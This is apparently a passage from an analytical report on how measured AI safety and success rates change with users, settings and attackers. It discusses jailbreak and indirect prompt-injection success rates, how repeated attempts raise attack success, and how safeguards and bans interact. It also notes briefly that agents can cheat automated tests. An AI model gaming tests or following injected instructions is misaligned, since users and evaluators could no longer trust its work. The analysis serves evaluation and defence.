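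Tests of harmful requests have become so easy for current models that developers remove the easy cases. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI dropped the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. Filtering like this can make a model look much worse. A model that fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts scores 99%, but if the tester removes 900 prompts that every model passes, the same 10 failures give a score of 90%. Grading errors can also distort comparisons between models on the filtered set. The fast version of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor, but part of the drop came from such errors.

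### Borderline requests

Many requests are acceptable from one person but not from another. A company's security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the same software, and the model usually can't check who is asking. The refusal rate on such requests mainly reflects the developer's decision about what to allow.

Developers often change the rules for what a model should refuse. Fable 5.1's safeguards let anyone ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's apparently did not. If this rule change lowers the refusal rate on security questions, the drop is little evidence of how well the model recognises danger. The rules also vary between users. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. According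 to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), vetted organisations in security and biomedical research can apply for the version with relaxed safeguards. When a developer opens a model to more teenagers or more biologists, its refusal rate may therefore change even if no individual user's answers do.

A filter that sorts prompts by topic can misjudge a whole field. Claude Fable 5 refused often on Agents' Last Exam, partly because safeguards had labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. For a company whose customers are mostly scientists, the exam would be a better guide to refusal rates than Anthropic's average across all sessions.

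Other requests become borderline only over several messages. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but usually no single message does. Astra did much better than earlier models.

Anthropic gives its models extra safety instructions on its own website, claude.ai, but businesses that build products through the API may not include them. In tests of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, these instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Anthropic also relied on them to address most of the regressions it found in how Claude Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm. The refusal rate on claude.ai is therefore probably more favourable than the rate in products that other companies build on the same model.

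### When the attacker reacts

A static attack test uses a fixed set of prompts. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the model's responses and changes tactics. Static tests are easy to repeat and let anyone compare a new model with earlier ones on the same prompts, but they measure resistance only to attacks already written down. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only known types of risk with predetermined triggers, while 33 search for new versions of risks that researchers partly understand.

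OpenAI's recent models have improved a great deal on known attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a model may have learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts in its static jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. This is a good precaution, though both halves still consist of prompts written to defeat past models.

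The same system card includes a harder, adaptive test, in which automated attackers converse with the model over several turns and the model fails if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This result is better evidence of general resistance than the static one. But OpenAI derived the attackers from its own red-teaming, so they may not use the methods that outsiders will find.

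GPT-5.2 appears to give disallowed responses far more often in adaptive tests than in static ones. Plushcap summarises a 30-minute evaluation with the testing tool Promptfoo, in which the rate of disallowed responses rose from 4.3% at baseline to 61.0% when the tool optimised single prompts and 78.5% when it attacked over several turns. The evaluation was short and automated, so it is weak evidence about the exact rates. But a few grading errors could not explain a rise from 4% to more than 60%, so the baseline alone would have been badly misleading about how the model responds to attacks.

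Users who mean no harm can also react to what a model says. OpenAI also simulates long conversations with users in distress, in which each message from the simulated user depends on the model's last reply. It reports the share of replies that follow its policies, which can be higher than the share of conversations in which every reply does. If each reply is safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

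### Agents that read untrusted content

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in web pages, emails or files that an agent reads. The user may be honest and the request harmless, so testing whether the model refuses bad requests would not detect this problem. Evaluators instead measure the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the hidden instruction.

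The published rates vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, as reported by VentureBeat. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI's card for Astra. The security company Gray Swan supplied the benchmark in the last four rows.

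| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
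| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 is the table's clearest case of a rate that doesn't carry over to another setting. The model resisted every attack when writing code, but about one attempt in six succeeded when it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on. A company that had tested it only as a coding agent would not have seen this risk in its own data before letting it operate a desktop.

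The two companies' Gray Swan results may not be comparable, because OpenAI's come from 1,810 curated attacks collected in early 2026 and Anthropic may have used a different set. Each company's results improved threefold from one model to the next.

The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Coding agents have improved as well. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives success rates for adaptive attacks of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. If the 0.41% is a rate per attempt rather than per scenario, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time.

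Results can also depend on who wrote the attacks. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, the average share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the Gray Swan figure for 15 attempts was 8.5%. The internal test uses GPT-Red, the same automated approach that OpenAI used to train Astra against injections, so Astra probably had more practice with attacks of that kind. The Gray Swan figure is therefore a better guide to how Astra would handle attackers outside OpenAI.

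In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's 52% is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary browsing. The revisions also make Astra's result more impressive, unless they were aimed at the weaknesses of older models.

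Astra beat Sol on harmful requests, harmless requests, jailbreaks and injections, so an evaluator could have identified the safer model using any one of these pools. Mythos 5.1, however, gave somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than recent Claude models, but was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection, so an evaluator with only one of these results would have misjudged the other.

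### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack that fails once may succeed later, and how much persistence helps depends on how vulnerability varies between targets. A target here is one thing the attacker wants from the system, such as a particular dangerous answer or a particular unauthorised payment. Let qᵢ be the chance that target i yields to a single attempt, which is close to the elicitation probability of a prompt. If repeated attempts on the same target are independent, the share of targets that yield within k attempts is

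B(k) = average over all targets of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ

Three invented systems all have an attack success rate of 1% on the first attempt.

| Attempts per target | Every target yields 1% of the time | One target in 10 yields 10% of the time, the rest never | One target in 100 always yields, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% | 1% |

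A test that allows one attempt per target can't distinguish these systems, even though a patient attacker will eventually get almost anything from the first and gain nothing by persisting with the last. For a given success rate on the first attempt, B(k) is highest when all targets are equally vulnerable, because further attempts on a target add nothing once one has succeeded. The first column is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who repeats attempts without learning from them. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it, since qᵢ then rises from one attempt to the next.

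In the graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and against 78.6% of targets within 200 attempts. If every target had been equally vulnerable, 78.6% would have yielded within about 8 attempts, 86% within 10, and practically all within 200. If some targets always yielded and the rest never did, the rate would have stayed at 17.8%. The actual result falls between these extremes. Persistence helped the attacker a great deal, but about a fifth of the targets resisted all 200 attempts.

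These two figures don't determine how many targets yield at attempt counts between them. They fit a system in which 21% of targets never yield and the others yield on 23% of attempts, so that about 72% would yield within 10 attempts. They fit equally well if vulnerability varies smoothly from target to target. A beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) fitted to the same figures gives about 50% within 10 attempts. Within 2,000 attempts, 79% would yield under the first model and about 89% under the second. A developer who expects attackers to make up to ten attempts, or thousands, needs results for that number of attempts.

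The same reasoning gives a range for the Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers' success rate against Astra was 8.5% within 15 attempts. Within 100 attempts, it would still be 8.5% if no attack on the remaining targets ever succeeds, or about 45% if all targets are equally vulnerable. For Opus 5, the range at 100 attempts is 2% to 13%. The Opus 4.6 results and the repeated-sampling tests by Angell and colleagues suggest that the true rate usually lies inside such a range.

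How vulnerability is distributed across agents matters less when the attacker doesn't care which agent they compromise. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page that 10,000 different agents will read can expect about 100 successes at an average rate of 1%, whether every agent is slightly vulnerable or one in a hundred is completely vulnerable, so the average is the right figure for that kind of attack.

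### How developers answer

Developers reply that few of their users are attackers and that an attacker who keeps trying will face other safeguards besides the model's refusals. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, offline abuse detection and stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, which gives it time to find attacks that its live filters miss.

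For ordinary harm, a high failure rate on attacks matters less if attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak like those in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 41% would produce 410 failures per million requests, and Astra's 8.5% would produce 85. The evidence that attackers are this rare is indirect. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, including some with harmless requests. This suggests that openly dangerous requests are uncommon, but the figure leaves out attacks that get past the safeguards. For severe harm, the number of attackers matters more than their share of users, and that number can grow with the user base even if the share stays the same.

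There is better evidence that layers of protection help. Safeguards reduced the success of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, a limited gain. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, every version with full production safeguards always refused the hazardous task, even when a version without the separate classifiers rarely refused. Anthropic judged Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. When it released Fable 5.1, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model.

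The value of banning accounts is harder to judge from published tests, because an attacker who gets 200 attempts in a test has no account to lose. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker with one account would succeed before being banned only about 17% of the time, whereas one who never faced a ban would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%. Because of bans, published attack rates could therefore greatly overstate the risk for a service that checks identities, but only slightly overstate it for one where anybody can open another account in a minute.

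Developers update their defences, sometimes quickly. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated configurations on 6 November. OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. However, updates that make a model refuse more can also make it refuse more benign requests, so a report that a model now refuses every request in a hazardous set is incomplete without the benign refusal rate.

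A new model also does not necessarily keep the last one's resistance to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing this resistance decline, and judges that the change only partly solved the problem. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers, and it behaved differently from the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra, which was released only two months earlier. Anyone who assumed that the new model had the older one's refusal rate would have missed the fault that SecureBio found.

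## Whether agents succeed less often as people hand them more

For work a model should do, rather than requests it should refuse, the relevant measure is the success rate. This rate could fall as people move beyond the tasks they first trusted an agent with, though better models could offset the fall by succeeding at tasks that earlier models failed. In Anthropic's published data, longer tasks fail more often at any given time, but the success rate did not drop between late 2025 and early 2026 as more people used Claude for more kinds of work.

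### Longer tasks fail more often

The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API transcripts from November 2025. The API transcripts mostly represent business use. Claude read each transcript, judged whether the task had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it alone.

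By that judgement, 67% of the chats and 49% of the API transcripts succeeded. On the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A straight line through the API results reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined much more slowly, and Anthropic had to extrapolate the line to about 19 hours to reach 50%.

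Anthropic compared these figures with the time horizons published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives each model a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long they take a person.

| | Claude.ai | API | METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at which success is 50% | about 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours | about 2 hours |
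| Who chooses the tasks | Users | Business customers | METR |
| What counts as one attempt | A whole conversation | One prompt and one reply | A whole task |
| Who judges success | Claude | Claude | Mostly automatic scoring |

Sonnet 4.5 is the natural comparison because Anthropic collected its data just before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about 5 hours. The live samples probably included other Claude models, so the table isn't strictly a comparison of one model with itself.

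METR fits a curve on which success depends on the ratio of the task's length, t, to the model's horizon, h:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The exponent b determines how steeply success falls, and success is 50% when t equals h. If we set b to 1 for illustration, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 29% of five-hour tasks. In the API results, success falls much less, from 60% to 45%. Success in live use is lower than this curve predicts on short tasks and higher on long ones, so users' choices can't simply be raising success at every task length.

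Some of the flatness may come from the measurements. Claude's time estimates contain errors, and if it labels some short tasks as long, the success rates of the two groups move closer together. Anthropic also averaged the results by type of task, using O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. One type, such as fixing software bugs, can include both a two-minute fix and a rewrite that takes days.

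The averaging probably affects the 3.5-hour figure as well. The typical API task would take a person 1.7 hours, and the fitted line gives a success rate of roughly 56% for tasks of that length, but the actual average is 49%. This is probably because the line gives rare types of task as much weight as common ones, and Claude does worse on the common ones. If the line kept its slope but passed through the actual average, it would reach 50% at about 1.4 hours, which is shorter than METR's figure. The 19-hour figure is even less certain, because the line is nearly flat and a small change in its slope moves the point where it crosses 50% by many hours.

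### What users' choices do to the rate

Anthropic says its data differ fundamentally from METR's because users choose the tasks, and they may inflate the observed success rate by holding back tasks they expect the model to fail. Users also consider how hard the problem is to set up and how much time they would save. Anthropic thinks that API customers choose tasks they can automate, while Claude.ai users choose tasks that benefit from back-and-forth. It also warns that a better model may not raise the observed success rate, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks.

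An invented example shows how this could happen. A company has 100 five-hour jobs, half of them well defined and half vague. Its staff give the older model all the well-defined jobs but only ten of the vague ones. When a better model arrives, they give it all 100 jobs.

| | Success on well-defined jobs | Success on vague jobs | Jobs handed over | Observed success | Success if staff handed over all 100 |
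|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 20% | 60 | 62% | 45% |
| Better model | 85% | 40% | 100 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The observed rate hardly changes, although the model has improved a great deal. The number of failures rises from 23 to about 38 because the staff now attempt more tasks. The observed rate alone shows neither change. A usage curve in basketball has the same problem when a player improves and takes more shots in the same season.

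Good evidence suggests that users don't bring a random sample of their work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Researchers may bring Claude data analysis because they find it tedious, so these figures don't show that they chose it because Claude succeeds at it.

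Task selection can also lower the observed success rate. In the January data, countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, and Anthropic suggests that people there may attempt harder tasks. If so, ranking countries by success rate would make users who attempt harder tasks look less competent.

Besides selection, Anthropic points to multi-turn conversation as an explanation for the slow decline on Claude.ai, because it lets users break a complex task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. This can raise the success rate even if users don't choose easier tasks. Suppose a task has five steps and Claude gets each one right 87% of the time. Without corrections, it completes the whole task about 50% of the time. If the user notices every failed step and Claude gets one more try at it, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 92%.

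The API sample can't capture this, because Anthropic can't link one request to the next and so analyses each prompt and reply separately. Some of these exchanges come from the middle of a longer job, so whether a reply counts as a success or a failure may differ from the outcome of the whole job. This could explain part of the gap between 49% and 67%, and the published figures don't show how much of the rest comes from selection and how much from correction.

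The difference matters when someone applies the success rate to work that people haven't yet handed over, as Anthropic does when it estimates Claude's effect on the economy. Allowing for failures cuts its estimate of the gain in annual labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.0. If the observed rates are high because users hold back the jobs that would fail, the cut should be larger for any part of the gain that depends on those jobs. If they are high because users correct Claude as it works, they may also hold for new jobs, but only where someone has time to correct it.

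### What happened when casual users arrived

Anthropic's next sample, from February 2026, came from a broader group of users. The sampling week overlapped with the company's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought in many first-time users. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on holiday.

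The success rate did not fall noticeably. PPC Land reports that in the March edition it was 73.1% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 66.7% for everyone else. The overall rate lies between these, so it was at worst about the same as November's 67%. If each group had half of the conversations, it would be about 70%. Claude judged the conversations both times, and Anthropic has found that different Claude models can classify the same material somewhat differently, so a change of a point or two would mean little.

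The change in the mix of tasks probably raised the success rate slightly. In November, Claude succeeded on 78% of requests for help with everyday personal matters but only 61% of software development requests. A shift of seven percentage points toward personal requests would raise the overall rate by about 1.2 points if they replaced work as hard as software development. Judged by these rates, wider use added easier cases here, contrary to the view that added cases are harder.

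But newer users succeeded less often than experienced ones, even though they made more of these simple requests. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, experienced users still succeeded more often, by about 3 percentage points, or about 4 after it also controlled for the model, country and type of use. Easier tasks can therefore have a lower success rate if the people requesting them are less skilled, which a developer would miss by forecasting success from the mix of tasks alone.

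Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better with practice, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Comparing people on the same task can't remove the selection caused by those departures. If 100 people sign up and the 30 with the worst results leave within six months, the remaining 70 will have a higher success rate even if nobody has learned anything. A study would have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations, but the March data come from a single week.

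One might have expected better models to raise the February rate further. Opus 4.5 came out between the two samples, and its horizon on METR's tasks was about 2.5 times that of Sonnet 4.5. On METR's curve, tasks would have to be 2.5 times as long to cancel that improvement, but the average length of Claude.ai tasks fell by about two minutes, to just over three hours of human work. With b = 1, the improvement would have raised success on a three-hour task from 40% to about 63%.

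The simplest explanation for the smaller change is that many conversations didn't use the new model. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition that Opus models served 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work, compared with 54% of Claude Code sessions. Vague requests and missing information also affect success in chat, and a longer horizon on well-specified software tasks may do little to help with them.

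The June edition gives no updated success rate in its main text, so the series doesn't show whether the February level lasted. It does report that the newest users use Claude for lower-paid work, and that people delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, even for the same kind of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. If correction by users is what keeps chat success high on long tasks, the chat rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude succeeds at work that people delegate in this way.

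### More valuable work in Claude Code

The best evidence that better models have kept pace with harder work comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over this period, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else.

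People handed over more valuable work and succeeded more often. This doesn't establish that the new work was harder for the agent, because a task can be valuable and still be easy for a model. It also doesn't show how much of the rise in success came from better models. If repairs fail more often than new code does, the decline in repair work alone would have raised the success rate. The rise in value, however, wasn't only due to a change in the mix of tasks, because value also rose within each category of building, operating and fixing software.

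Users also seem to send harder work to better models. The March edition found that the share of Claude.ai conversations using Opus rises by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage normally paid for the task. On the API, it rises by 2.8 points. As a result, success falls less steeply with difficulty than it would for any single model.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code uses a looser and a stricter definition of success. The stricter one, verified success, requires Claude to judge that the user achieved their goal and to find hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert.

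| Rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Troubled sessions that users abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 19% |
| Intermediate and above | 28–33% | 91–92% | 5–7% |

A session counts as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Many successful sessions leave no hard evidence, so novices' verified rate of 15% doesn't mean that the other 85% of their sessions failed. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user occupation, so experts' choice of tasks is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

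Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, which an accountant may have without knowing how to program. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This suggests that agents can spread beyond programmers with only a modest loss of success. The loss would be much larger if the new users didn't understand the work they were delegating.

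The size of the expertise effect is open to doubt because Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success. It looked partly at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may look more expert because the session went smoothly. Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records, such as whether the code changed, but those records can't be used to tell how much a person knew beforehand.

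### Less approval, more interruption

People also hand agents more by letting them act with less supervision. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

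Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, though the comparison involves different people and has the same survivorship problem as the chat data. Interrupting the agent can also prevent a mistake only if the user notices the problem in time, and Anthropic doesn't report whether auto-approved sessions succeed as often as supervised ones.

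Results from inside Anthropic are more direct evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If success had depended mainly on users' corrections, fewer interventions should have lowered it, so better models or better instructions must have more than made up for the difference. However, Anthropic's employees are unusually skilled users of its tools, and the success rate could still be low after doubling.

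Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length, about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a person would need and the other measures how long Claude ran.

This comparison also relies on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work. On METR's curve with b = 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 33 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 3 minutes. Users who let an agent work alone only briefly may therefore be judging it correctly.

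People also seem to supervise harder work less. On the API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. API success was also lowest on long tasks. Claude partly offsets this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex Claude Code tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

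As agents take on more work, people can correct only so much of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. Employees who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Output per person rose anyway, and employees have begun to build tools for monitoring agents. But a success rate measured when one person watched one agent may not hold when the same person is responsible for six.

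### Tasks that developers kept out of a study

In one experiment, people's choice of tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second study that August with 57 developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

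By the second study, many developers did not want to risk having to work without AI, and 30% to 50% told METR (2026) in a survey that they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others declined to take part, and METR thinks that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed.

The measured effects were small and uncertain. Developers who had also been in the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit is probably at least this large, but considers the estimates an unreliable guide to its size.

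Withholding even a few tasks can have a large effect on the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9.6 hours with it, plus one task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer withholds the last task, the study measures a saving of 4%. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut the total from 110 hours to about 88, a saving of 20%.

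Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people select the tasks before the assignment happens. The developers in METR's study held back the tasks the agent was best at, because they would lose time if the study took it away. People using an agent at work hold back the tasks it might fail on, since they lose time when it fails, so the bias in Anthropic's usage data runs in the opposite direction. People's choices can therefore lower the measured performance of AI as well as raise it, and an analyst has to consider what the people choosing stood to lose.

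METR found other distortions too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their time records unreliable. METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would remove the developers' choice of tasks, but METR would have to decide which tasks represent their work.

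### Two standards for finished code

Coding benchmarks fix the tasks in advance, so users' choices can't affect the score. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, has 500 problems from real software projects and checks each solution with automatic tests. In February 2026, when leading models were solving about 80% of the problems, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first makes scores too high and the second makes them too low, so the size of the net error is unclear.

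The company Cognition launched an alternative benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes it as a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Grading covers correctness, the quality of the agent's tests, style, and whether the change stays within the scope of the request. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a list of criteria written by a maintainer.

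In October, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which also tests whether a maintainer would merge the work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That is about 30 points below the scores of older and weaker models on SWE-bench Verified.

Harder tasks probably explain part of the gap. Cognition wanted challenging problems, and one of the subsets Epoch AI lists for version 1.1 contains only the 100 hardest. But the standard for success also changed. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 80% of a set of tasks, and maintainers would accept 61% of the passing solutions as they stand. The same code would score 80% by the tests and 49% by the maintainers' standard. Exposure in training could widen the gap further, since a model may reproduce a known solution to an old problem but has to work out a new one. Agents can also cheat on automatic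 tests, for instance by writing code that passes them without solving the problem.

The two scores alone don't show how much each cause contributes. Evaluators could find out by having maintainers grade solutions to SWE-bench problems, or by scoring FrontierCode solutions with the tests alone. Until then, a team that reviews every change may find the test-based rate useful, because its reviewers can repair code that works but doesn't meet the project's standards. A team that lets an agent merge its own work needs a rate measured by the maintainers' standard, and should expect it to be lower even if the tasks stay the same.

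## Whether incident rates rise as systems enter new conditions

Incident rates cover failures that injure someone, break a rule or exceed an agent's permissions. These are worse than a coding agent failing a task, which usually wastes some of the user's time. Driverless taxis have the longest public record from which a rate can be calculated, because one large operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes has not risen as its service has grown. But that rate largely excludes the company's most publicised problems of 2026, which occurred on freeways, flooded roads and streets with stopped school buses.

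### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), an early paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. That distance is too short to serve as a baseline, because at Waymo's recent rates it would produce only about five injury crashes.

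Waymo's online safety hub covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It counts every crash in which any road user was hurt, whoever was at fault, and compares the rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Release, by last month of data | Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Human benchmark | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81.4% |
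| Waymo, December 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 81.7% |
| Waymo, March 2026 | 220.6 million | 156 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 81.9% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82.1% |

The crash counts follow from the published percentages and match the sum of the counts for individual cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the end date for the first row. The table appears to support Waymo's claim, reported in June 2026 in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), that its safety record had held steady while the service expanded significantly.

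### Separating the newest miles

Each figure in the table covers all of Waymo's driverless miles up to that date, so a recent change has little effect on it. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled between March and June 2026, the new miles would have included about 72 injury crashes, but the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%. Waymo pools all its miles and software versions because smaller samples have less statistical power, which is a fair reason, but pooling hides the rate on newly added miles.

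Subtracting each release from the next gives an estimate of the incident rate for the period between them. The table also shows crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, because that count depends less on whether somebody reports an injury.

| Period | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All driving to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 |
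| October to December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.36 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |

The row for early 2026 includes all 5.4 million of Waymo's miles in Atlanta, some of them from 2025, because the hub added the city in that release. Without Atlanta, the injury rate for the quarter is 0.65.

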